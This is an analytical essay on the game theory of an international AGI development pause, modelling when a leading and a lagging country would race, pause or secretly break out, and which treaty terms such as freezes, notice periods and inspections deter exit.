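Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that are exactly alike. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, gets *A*, and the second gets *B*. If one accelerates alone, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a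 cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose being first is worth 100 to a country and being second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 20 per cent chance of being first. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If the cost is below 24, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 24, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does best by accelerating too.

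Subversion cannot occur in the RAND model, even if one country were ahead, because a single country's acceleration brings the whole harm and pausing alone makes nobody safer. In the model with four worlds, a careful leader may still win and avoid the catastrophe, which gives it a reason to pause alone. The case for a unilateral pause therefore depends partly on whether a careful winner could protect everyone from a reckless rival. If the rival could still finish its system later and lose control of it, the RAND assumption that one country's acceleration brings the whole harm is closer to the truth.

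### Should the laggard pause first?

Some people who want a pause suggest that the laggard should pause first. If it cannot win, it loses nothing by stopping, and its stopping would let the leader slow down too.

This "pause from behind" makes sense for the laggard if it has no chance of catching up at both sides' present speeds, the leader will not slow down enough to be overtaken, the laggard would rather survive under a victorious rival than risk losing control of AI, and second place brings nothing worth racing for. The leader should pause in response if it would notice the laggard resuming, could resume quickly enough to stay ahead, and expects no breakthrough that would wipe out its lead.

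Roussel and colleagues have the two states choose at the same time, but their formulas can also be used to test the idea when the laggard moves first and the leader sees its choice. When the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the cost of lost control is 0.5, the two states are in Preemption. If the laggard races, the leader races too, and the laggard gets 0.01. If the laggard pauses, the leader prefers to pause as well, and the laggard gets 0.10, so it does better by pausing first. At a cost of 2, the laggard does better by racing, because the leader would pause anyway and the laggard gets 0.18.

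The main weakness is that the laggard loses its reason to pause once the leader pauses too. A laggard with almost no chance against a racing leader may have a good one against a paused leader. At a cost of 0.5, the laggard could raise its payoff from 0.10 to 0.26 by secretly resuming after the leader had stopped. The leader would then get 0.64, compared with 0.76 if it had kept racing. It should answer the laggard's pause with its own only if it puts the chance of the laggard secretly resuming below about 56 per cent.

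When the Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests alone in 1985, the Reagan administration thought the United States needed its own tests and did not follow. A leader has to be at least somewhat afraid of the technology to follow a laggard that pauses first. The pause also has to be long enough to make the technology safer, or neither side gains anything from it.

### Is pausing always the losing move?

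The opposite argument is that no rational state can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. In game theory terms, pausing is *dominated*, meaning that racing does better whatever the rival does. The argument rests on three claims. Cooperation depends on the threat of future retaliation, which disappears once one side wins. A rival could build superintelligence in secret, because forbidden research can look like permitted research. And a state that cannot estimate the odds should choose the option it would regret least in the worst case, which is racing.

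The first claim is too strong. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI may arrive and end the game. Both countries show restraint until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If the yearly returns from ordinary AI are the same at either pace, restraint holds when

*c* > (chance that AGI arrives in a round) × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

With the numbers above and a 5 per cent chance of arrival in each round, the cost has to exceed only 1.2 rather than 24. At 50 per cent it has to exceed 12. A round represents the time one country can accelerate before the other follows, so restraint is hard only if that time is long compared with the time left until somebody wins. The model makes restraint look easier in one respect, because it assumes that accelerating does not change the chance of arrival.

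The second claim is the strongest, because a slow response to cheating would recreate the conditions of a single-round game. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, but the race is to reach a level of capability, and better algorithms could reach it with less computing power. Evidence of cheating could still accumulate, since large projects need people, electricity and buildings.

The third claim depends on leaving catastrophe out. In Roussel and colleagues' units, a state that pauses and loses a race it could have won regrets at most 1. A state that races and loses control, when a mutual pause would have been safe, regrets at least the harm from losing control. If that harm is above 1, a state following the rule of least regret pauses.

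In the four-worlds model, if the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, pausing is dominated for the laggard over a wide range, whenever the harm from lost control is below about 3.7. Pausing is never dominated for that leader, which prefers to pause if the laggard pauses, even when catastrophe is no worse than losing. This dominance argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a laggard's promises, but a poor reason for a leader to reject a pause that it can verify.

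### Signing in order to leave

These models test whether a state would rather pause or race from its present position. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their game is played once and that a sequence of moves would be more realistic. Aarne and Petrie treat joining an agreement as another round of the same game, and nothing in their model changes the odds during membership. In the repeated RAND model, a country can break its restraint, but the countries stay equal, so neither can gain an advantage by joining. None of the models includes a state that signs an agreement intending to leave it.

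Adding such a state changes the result. In the case where the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning and a cost of 2, the laggard would race at once and get 0.18. Suppose it instead signs, halves the capability gap during the pause (as the laggard in the illustrative model does under a cap), and then races while the leader is still paused. Its chance of winning rises to 60 per cent and its payoff to 0.33. The leader gets 0.22, less than half of the 0.57 it would have got if the laggard had refused to sign. If the leader noticed immediately and raced as well, the laggard would get −0.09, compared with 0.25 if it had stayed in the pause.

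## How long does an AI pause leave time to answer a secret breakout?

In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that a pause between a leader and a laggard six months behind can hold for almost 19 months. After that, the laggard could catch up so quickly that the burden of the inspections needed to deter it would outweigh what either side gains from pausing. Recent evidence suggests that computing power is growing more slowly than the example assumes, which would let the pause last longer, but also that a leader might need months to restart, which would shorten it.

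### How fast can the laggard catch up?

The laggard's own research covers a fixed distance each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. Let *a* be the speed of the laggard's own research, *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *G* the gap when the leader halts. The catch-up time is then

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

Suppose the laggard is six months behind and keeping pace with the leader, so it makes one month of progress per month. Diffusion supplies 13.3 per cent of the gap per month, or 0.797 months, and the laggard's own research supplies the other 0.203. If the leader stops and the laggard continues, the laggard catches up in ln(1 + 0.797/0.203)/0.133, which is 12 months.

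| Months since the leader halted | Gap left (months of progress) | Laggard's speed (leader's normal speed = 1) | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The laggard closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. If it had kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

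The 12 months are a judgement from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses those estimates to work out the share of progress that diffusion must supply, which is 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. The numbers in the full model differ slightly from the worked case because computing power grows and better AI speeds up research. In the full model, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, and the laggard's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed.

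A leader that slows down instead of halting stays ahead if its research moves at least as fast as the laggard's own. In Gan's example, this takes about 0.86 per cent of the leader's computing power. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to respond if the laggard sped up.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

If both sides pause, the gap stays the same, but companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research runs twice as fast with four times the computing power. The laggard's own research could therefore run twice as fast after a one-year pause and four times as fast after a two-year pause, though diffusion does not speed up.

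Doubling the speed of the laggard's own research in the formula above cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and quadrupling the speed cuts it to 5.1. These results are close to the full model's 8.61 and 5.74. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would be in time if it began on the first day of the pause, but more than a month too late if it began at month 12.

A shorter pause would avoid this but improve safety less. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause in which safety research continues cuts this to 27 per cent after 12 months, 7 per cent after 24 and 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures apply if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other country's programme. If it cannot, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent, because the other country goes on to finish its own system with weaker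 safety research.

### What will each side pay to deter a breakout?

The payoffs of 2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6 come from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value.

| What the country does | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
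|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances while its rival pauses | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances, and so does its rival | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma and both countries advance. Inspections may let a country discover its rival's secret advance in time to restart, in which case the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

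The inspectors must make the discovery within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive inspection. If they would find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the window is *w* months long, deterrence requires

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

At the start of the pause, *w* is 12 months and *m* must be at least 0.032, at which rate finding a secret programme takes 31 months on average. This lowers each side's payoff by 27 × *m*, or 0.86. Neither side will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from pausing together and from racing, so *m* cannot exceed 0.0556. The minimum *m* is 0.383/*w*, which reaches that maximum when *w* falls to 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. The laggard's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

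| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

This monitoring only removes the incentive to cheat, and a laggard that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and reduce each side's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The pause therefore holds only if the laggard's government weighs the odds as the model assumes. Even then, both sides may race, because a government that expects its rival to break out does better by breaking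 out too.

### What moves the date?

Changing one assumption at a time can move the date by more than a year in either direction.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
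| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The laggard does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| The laggard's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| The laggard has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. A secret programme started after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart. Each month of delay in restarting shortens the response window by a month and the agreement by about four months.

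An agreement can also commit both sides to the same safety research and let inspectors check it. The laggard then learns as much about safety as the leader, which in Gan's simulation cuts the risk under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs raises the value of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and inspection more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

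Countries with nearly equal capability have less time to respond to a secret breakout because more of the laggard's progress comes from its own research, which, unlike copying, does not slow as the gap closes. If their capabilities are equal, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the time to respond depends on how large a lead must be to matter. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause can hold until month 12.4, but if it takes only six months, no agreement is possible.

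The length of the lead matters just as much, and estimates of it differ. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek says its V4 model trails the frontier by about three to six months, while CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind. If diffusion supplied 80 per cent of the laggard's progress, a laggard three months behind would catch up in about six months, too soon for an agreement to start, while one eight months behind would take about 16 months.

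The parties could also pause at a lower level. *AI breakout time* (2026), an essay that borrows from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, proposes a limit low enough that a skilled rogue team would need two to three years to build gravely dangerous AI. If someone leaked a better training method, the authorities would lower the limit, which would restore some of the lost time. However, governments may find it hard to make companies destroy their best models.

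### Why the agreement may also have an opening date

Deterrence works only if the leader would really restart after discovering a breakout. Restarting wins back its share of control but turns a one-sided advance into a race. It is worth doing if

(chance of surviving a race) × (value of its share of control) > extra development cost + extra risk to its own survival.

With the payoffs above, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the leader restarts. In Gan's simulation, however, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the left side falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost of 0.6 alone. The leader would rather stay paused and let the laggard pull ahead, as in the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues. Because the laggard knows this, no amount of inspection deters it.

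Governments that think the danger of a race is overwhelming cannot credibly threaten to end a pause agreement. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the usual monitoring cost, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, with a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat is credible from the first day. But pausing is then worth less, so the two sides almost immediately stop being willing to pay for inspections.

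Waiting might also make a later race more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) argues that a race after a long pause would be much faster than one today because unused computing power would have piled up. If the risk today is about 10 per cent because scarce computing power slows progress, a pause that ended the scarcity could raise it sharply. In Gan's model, safety research outweighs this effect because a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If safety research is less productive than this, the leader's threat may never become credible.

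### Is computing power growing this fast?

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months rather than every six. The amount added each quarter has grown at about the same rate since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though not statistically significant ones. Refitting Gan's equations to a nine-month doubling moves the last month in which the pause can hold from 18.9 to about 27.

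Two other measures fit the six-month doubling better. OpenAI's own computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, partly because newer chips run them more efficiently. If agents come to do most AI research, that capacity may matter more than the number of chips.

A secret programme, however, uses only the laggard's computing power, not the world's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because export controls and China's limited chip production hold Chinese companies back. Slower growth in the laggard's computing power would directly lengthen the response window.

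The laggard's starting computing power matters even more. In Gan's example, the laggard's own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its computing power. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent, or almost a fifth as much. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, China's own research could run at about 43 per cent of the American speed. This is close to the row in the table above where the pause can hold only until month 2.5.

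China could not use all of that computing power in secret, because much of it serves customers and inspectors would be watching the large data centres. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. On the square-root rule, it would work at about 18 per cent of their earlier speed, close to the 13 per cent in Gan's example. If inspectors could also stop the hidden stock of chips from growing, the catch-up time would shrink only slightly, and much more slowly than Gan calculates.

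A laggard might instead seize its declared data centres openly. Inspectors would notice immediately, so the delay in the leader's response would depend only on how long it took to restart. If the laggard's own research ran at 42 per cent of the leader's speed, it could catch up in 7.6 months at the start of the pause but only 2.6 months by month 24. A leader that needed three months to restart would then do so after the laggard had caught up.

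Unused algorithms can accumulate during a pause, as computing power does. Under Plan A, companies could publish new algorithms but could not use those judged too dangerous. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned ones almost at once. Gan's model doesn't include this stockpile, so in this respect it overestimates how long the parties would have to respond.

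*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) finds that progress in other fields rarely jumped after a halt, which is somewhat reassuring. The American navy between the world wars may be a partial exception. AI may differ from these cases, because AI companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers during a pause, whereas little work usually goes into a halted technology.

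### How quickly do ideas spread?

At Gan's rate of diffusion, a laggard that did no research of its own would still close half of any gap in about six and a half months. The few known cases are roughly consistent with this. According to Epoch AI, several companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Both were single breakthroughs, and outsiders could see that they had worked, so they may have spread faster than ordinary improvements.

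Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* estimates that someone inside an AI company knows about as much as an outsider will know 2.5 months later from public sources and rumour. This is one researcher's guess, though it is close to the median view of the company staff they asked. Learning about a method also takes less time than making it work.

There is better evidence that diffusion weakens near the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the most capable models, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Among less capable models, companies' own techniques and shared advances in algorithms mattered more. A laggard can therefore close much of the gap by copying but needs computing power for the last part. Epoch AI similarly judges that distillation can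 shrink a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but probably cannot close it.

A leader that wants more time can try to slow diffusion. Halving the speed of diffusion would lengthen Gan's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. But knowledge of algorithms is hard to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Withholding the strongest models from customers would make them harder to distil, but the leader would lose the money customers pay for them.

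### How long would a restart take?

No leading AI company has halted for long and then restarted, so the restart delay has to be estimated from its parts. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for a single new training run. If a leader needed three months to get back to full speed, Gan's pause could hold only until about month 7. If it needed more than about 5.1 months, the pause could not hold even on its first day, because subtracting that delay from the 12 months of catch-up time would leave a response window shorter than the critical 6.89 months.

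How quickly the leader could respond to a secret breakout depends on how the two sides pause. The AI Futures Project suggests that an agreement made without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips. With preparation, engineers could refit data centres to serve customers but not train new models. Either method would make a secret breakout harder, but the leader would have to reverse the changes before responding. A restart would be faster if the chips kept running and companies stockpiled training data during the pause, which the project sees as a loophole.

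Keeping skilled staff may be easier during an AI pause than it was in 1962, when Kennedy thought it impossible to keep weapons scientists waiting for tests that might never happen. If safety research continues during the pause, many of the same people will have work on the same machines. But not everyone would stay in practice at building larger models, and the specialists who do that might leave during a long pause.

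### Does drawing level decide anything?

Gan's game assumes that a laggard wins control if it overtakes the frozen leader, but the simulation does not support this. If the laggard breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the laggard gets ahead, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the laggard has nobody to copy and its own research is slow, while the leader restarts with eight times the research capacity it had when the pause began. In that case, a breakout helps the laggard only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in cyber warfare.

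This result depends on the laggard being weak. If its own research ran at 42 per cent of the leader's speed, it would finish in about 31 months under the same equations, five months before the leader was due to restart.

The payoffs are also assumptions, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values given to survival and control. If each side valued control at 8 instead of 4, cheating would be more tempting and the last month would fall from 18.9 to about 11. The length of the takeoff has little effect. If AI took 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating its own engineering to surpassing human scientists, the last month would move only to 19.1.

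The game also treats each review of the agreement as a one-off decision. Repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, but if both sides could calculate that the pause would fail in month 19, it could unravel well before then, as the cap does in the illustrative example.

Finally, every discovery in the model is true and public. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a real violation that American officials misread for years, and the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020 remains unproven. A leader that must restart within months may have to decide on similarly unclear evidence, and if it restarts by mistake, it ends an agreement that the laggard was keeping.

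## Which treaty terms make opportunistic exit less attractive?

Terms that keep the laggard from catching up, or let the leader respond sooner, deter a secret breakout. Notice periods and exit clauses affect only a state that leaves openly. Close inspection helps detect a breakout sooner, but rivals often refuse it because inspectors can also learn how to attack the state they inspect.

In the illustrative model, the laggard gets 33.25 by complying and 44 by secretly breaking out of the cap after a year. Each month of head start is worth 4 to it. To deter this breakout, a treaty term has to take away about 2.7 months of head start or impose an equivalent penalty. To deter a breakout after two years, the term would have to take away about 8.7 months, because the laggard has gained on the leader in the meantime.

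### A freeze or a cap?

Under the cap, the laggard would lawfully gain six months in the first year, and a freeze takes all of that away. This burdens the laggard's government, which has to defend a gap that never narrows. Japan's navy minister had to do this after 1922, and his opponents eventually took over the navy.

A freeze fails if the gap narrows anyway. If leaks and espionage let the laggard close the gap by a fifth of a month every month, a breakout would be worthwhile from month 17, compared with month 7 under the cap.

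The level at which the parties freeze also matters. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much less when both sides already have many. This protection is weaker for a technology that becomes decisive only beyond some threshold, because a small secret advance could cross it.

### Notice periods

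A notice period lets the leader prepare before the laggard is free of the cap. In the example, a laggard that openly leaves after two years without notice gets a payoff of 42, because the leader needs four months to restart and the laggard has that long as a head start. Three months' notice cuts the head start to one month and the payoff from leaving to 33, just below the 33.25 from complying. If the leader's restart delay had grown to eight months, the treaty would need seven months' notice.

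A notice period should therefore be nearly as long as the restart delay. The six months in the 1996 test ban treaty would be too short, because the United States would need years to prepare a fully instrumented test.

Notice requirements do nothing against a secret breakout, and a state can evade them, as North Korea did in 2003 when it claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. A leader that discovers a breakout but must give notice before responding also adds its own notice period to the laggard's head start, so the treaty needs to release the injured party at once.

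Negotiators seem to choose notice and waiting periods to suit the problem they face. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied 86 agreements, and Helfer reports that treaties with an *enforcement problem*, where each party gains by defecting while the others cooperate, tend to have longer notice periods. Treaties with a commitment problem tend to have longer *waiting periods*, which bar withdrawal for the first few years. A treaty between technological rivals has both problems, so by this logic it needs both terms.

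Long notice periods may even attract members by protecting each from sudden departures by the others. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few such agreements exist. States were also more likely to sign treaties whose exit clauses resembled ones they had accepted before, so some of these choices may reflect habit more than strategy.

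A waiting period and a notice period together can outlast the government that wants to leave. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) note that the country was outside the agreement for just 107 days.

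A government can also change its mind during the notice period, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a withdrawal at any time before it takes effect (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). South Africa gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court and revoked it the following March. The same right lets a state use notice as a bargaining threat, as North Korea did in 1993.

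### How long should an agreement last?

A fixed end date can undermine even a freeze. The laggard's payoff of 33.25 for complying with a freeze depends on the agreement continuing. A breakout is worth 20, so the laggard stays. But if the freeze expires and an open race follows, staying is worth only 6, so the laggard would break out before the expiry date unless it thought the chance of renewal was better than about 51 per cent.

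Scheduled reviews do less harm if the agreement continues by default. Of the 2,519 investment treaties that Huikuri and Shim classified, 35 per cent renew automatically unless a party gives notice during a set window, usually in the months before the term ends. Technological rivals could use the same rule. A leader that knew when its rival could lawfully leave would need to be most prepared only around that date, though a secret breakout could still come at any time.

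Reviews also let the parties adjust their shares. After a year under the cap, the leader could raise the laggard's share of the prize from 35 to 47 per cent. The laggard would get 44.65 by staying, slightly more than by breaking out. The leader would keep 50.35, more than the 48 it would by then expect from a race. After month 18, no division would satisfy both. A review can save an agreement that the leader has already joined, but it gives the leader no reason to join, since the leader expected 54 from racing at the start.

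States ask for longer commitments from partners they trust less. Huikuri and Shim studied treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. They measured the length of each commitment by adding the initial term, the notice period and the time protection continues after exit, and found a range of six months to 51 years. When the richer country was a democracy, it agreed to longer commitments with autocracies than with other democracies. In their main estimates, these commitments were about 2.7 years longer with a fully autocratic partner than with a fully democratic one. When the richer country was an autocracy, it made no such distinction.

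Huikuri and Shim's explanation is that a democracy wants to bind an unreliable partner but also wants to be able to change its own policy after an election. A technological leader would face the same dilemma, because the terms that bind its partner bind it too.

Investment treaties and caps differ in whom extra time helps. An investor's factory is already in the host country, so each extra year of protection helps the investor's government. Under a cap, each extra month lets the laggard catch up a little more. A leader that distrusts the laggard should want a long freeze, but has reason to keep a cap short and agree beforehand on a freeze to follow it.

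The length of an agreement also affects how much the parties invest in technology before it ends. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models climate treaties between countries that also invest in clean technology. A country with good technology can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask more of it at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest too little when a new negotiation is near, and a long treaty reduces this underinvestment. In the model, only large groups commit to long treaties, which gives each country a reason to join.

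Rivals in a race have the opposite incentive, because a stronger position brings better terms. They are likely to invest more when a treaty is about to expire, as American and Japanese naval designers did before the limits on battleships lapsed in 1936.

### Reasons and escalator clauses

Requiring a state to give reasons for withdrawing makes a declared exit politically harder, but the state generally judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023) shows that the ABM Treaty's wording on "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests" recurs in treaties on nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons.

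A state can try to broaden the "extraordinary events" clause in advance by declaring what it would count as such an event. After the negotiations on New START, Russia declared that a build-up of American missile defences could qualify. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, replied that such statements did not change anyone's legal obligations. But Washington did learn from the declaration what might make Russia leave, and providing that warning is probably the most useful function of a clause that requires reasons for withdrawal.

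An outside judge would make the clause stronger. In trade, a country that imposes emergency tariffs must show that it meets set criteria, and other members of the World Trade Organization can challenge it before a panel, as they did over American steel tariffs in 2002. But rivals in a race for a decisive technology would be very unlikely to let a court decide when they could resume.

An escalator clause lets the leader respond sooner if suspicion is enough to trigger it, as it was for the three naval powers in 1938. The three months of consultation in their clause would not delay the response if the leader could prepare in the meantime. If the leader in the example had to wait three months before it could begin preparing, the laggard would work alone for ten months instead of seven, and a breakout after a year would be worth 56. A clause triggered by suspicion can also be invoked by mistake,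 or give a party that wants to build more an excuse to do so.

### Why rivals refuse inspection

If the leader needs four months to restart, inspectors would have to discover a breakout at month 12 within about nine days to make it unattractive. If the leader can restart in two months, inspectors have more than two months to discover it.

Coe and Vaynman explain why rivals seldom agree to inspection this close. In their model, one state can secretly arm, and the other can respond with war or an arms race. A deal must meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that the risk of discovery must be high enough to deter secret arming. The *security requirement* is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the deal. Greater openness makes the first requirement easier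 to meet and the second harder, so a deal is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both.

Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states together. The monitored state could get 40 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and the monitoring state could get 50 by attacking without information from inspections. Both will keep to any split that gives the monitored state at least 40 and the monitoring state at least 50. If inspections raise the value of an attack to 65, no split can satisfy both, because they would need 105 in total, even if neither state wanted to cheat.

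The two requirements are easier to reconcile when inspectors only have to visit large civilian plants, which hold few other secrets. Weapons work in small buildings on military bases is harder to find, and visits there reveal much more. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close inspection of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

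Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring gave away no military secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of any arming at once and be no worse off than without a deal. This does not carry over to a moratorium that halts the leader's own programme, because restarting takes the leader time that it would not have lost had it never signed. The laggard in the example can therefore eventually gain by leaving openly and without notice, even though the leader knows at once.

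Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from three periods. In Iraq after the Gulf War, the same security office concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to presidential palaces or sites connected with this office. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons.

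Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because it feared exposing how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Limits on capital ships needed no inspectors because spies and journalists could see the ships under construction. They could judge the number of ships more easily than their size, as with the *Yamato*.

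The talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s show how changing the inspection method can rescue a deal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

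The Iraqi evidence is the most direct, because it includes the regime's private discussions. The claim that the problem is widespread is harder to test. The three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but this figure measures the size of the races, not how often fear of inspection prevented a deal. Domestic politics and simple distrust were also present in each period.

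Coe and Vaynman suggest that rivals could use a neutral inspector, which would report only whether a state was complying. This works only if both sides trust the inspector to keep their secrets, and they might not, because inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated. Better satellites and other remote sensors avoid this problem because they don't need on-site access.

### Staying ready and joining in stages

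The leader can restart faster if it stays ready during the treaty. If detection still takes three months, the leader would have to restart in about 1.3 months instead of four to make a breakout at month 12 unattractive. Maintaining this readiness takes money and skilled people, who stay only if they have real work to do. Underground tests provided such work after 1963. The laggard may also see readiness as preparation for the leader's own exit. A treaty could reduce this fear by stating what each side may keep on standby and letting inspectors check it.

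Entry in stages lets the parties learn before they take large risks. The best order for unequal rivals is probably inspection, then a freeze, and only then any lawful catching up. The leader would keep working during the first stage, so it could see how quickly inspectors detect a violation before it froze its own work. North Korea followed a different order, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty six years before its inspections began.

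The main drawback of a staged treaty is that the race and its dangers continue during the early stages. A patient state may also comply while the stakes are low and break out once they are high, like Axelrod's double agent waiting for a big event. Good behaviour in the early stages shows that the inspectors can do their job, but it is weaker evidence of what the laggard will do later.

### Making the leaver pay

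*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer, 2010) treats exit costs as something states can set through withdrawal clauses, clauses that end an agreement on a fixed date, and the choice of whether to make it legally binding. A treaty can also take back what a state gained as a member. To deter exit in the example, it would have to take back about 2.7 of the six months the laggard gained in the first year.

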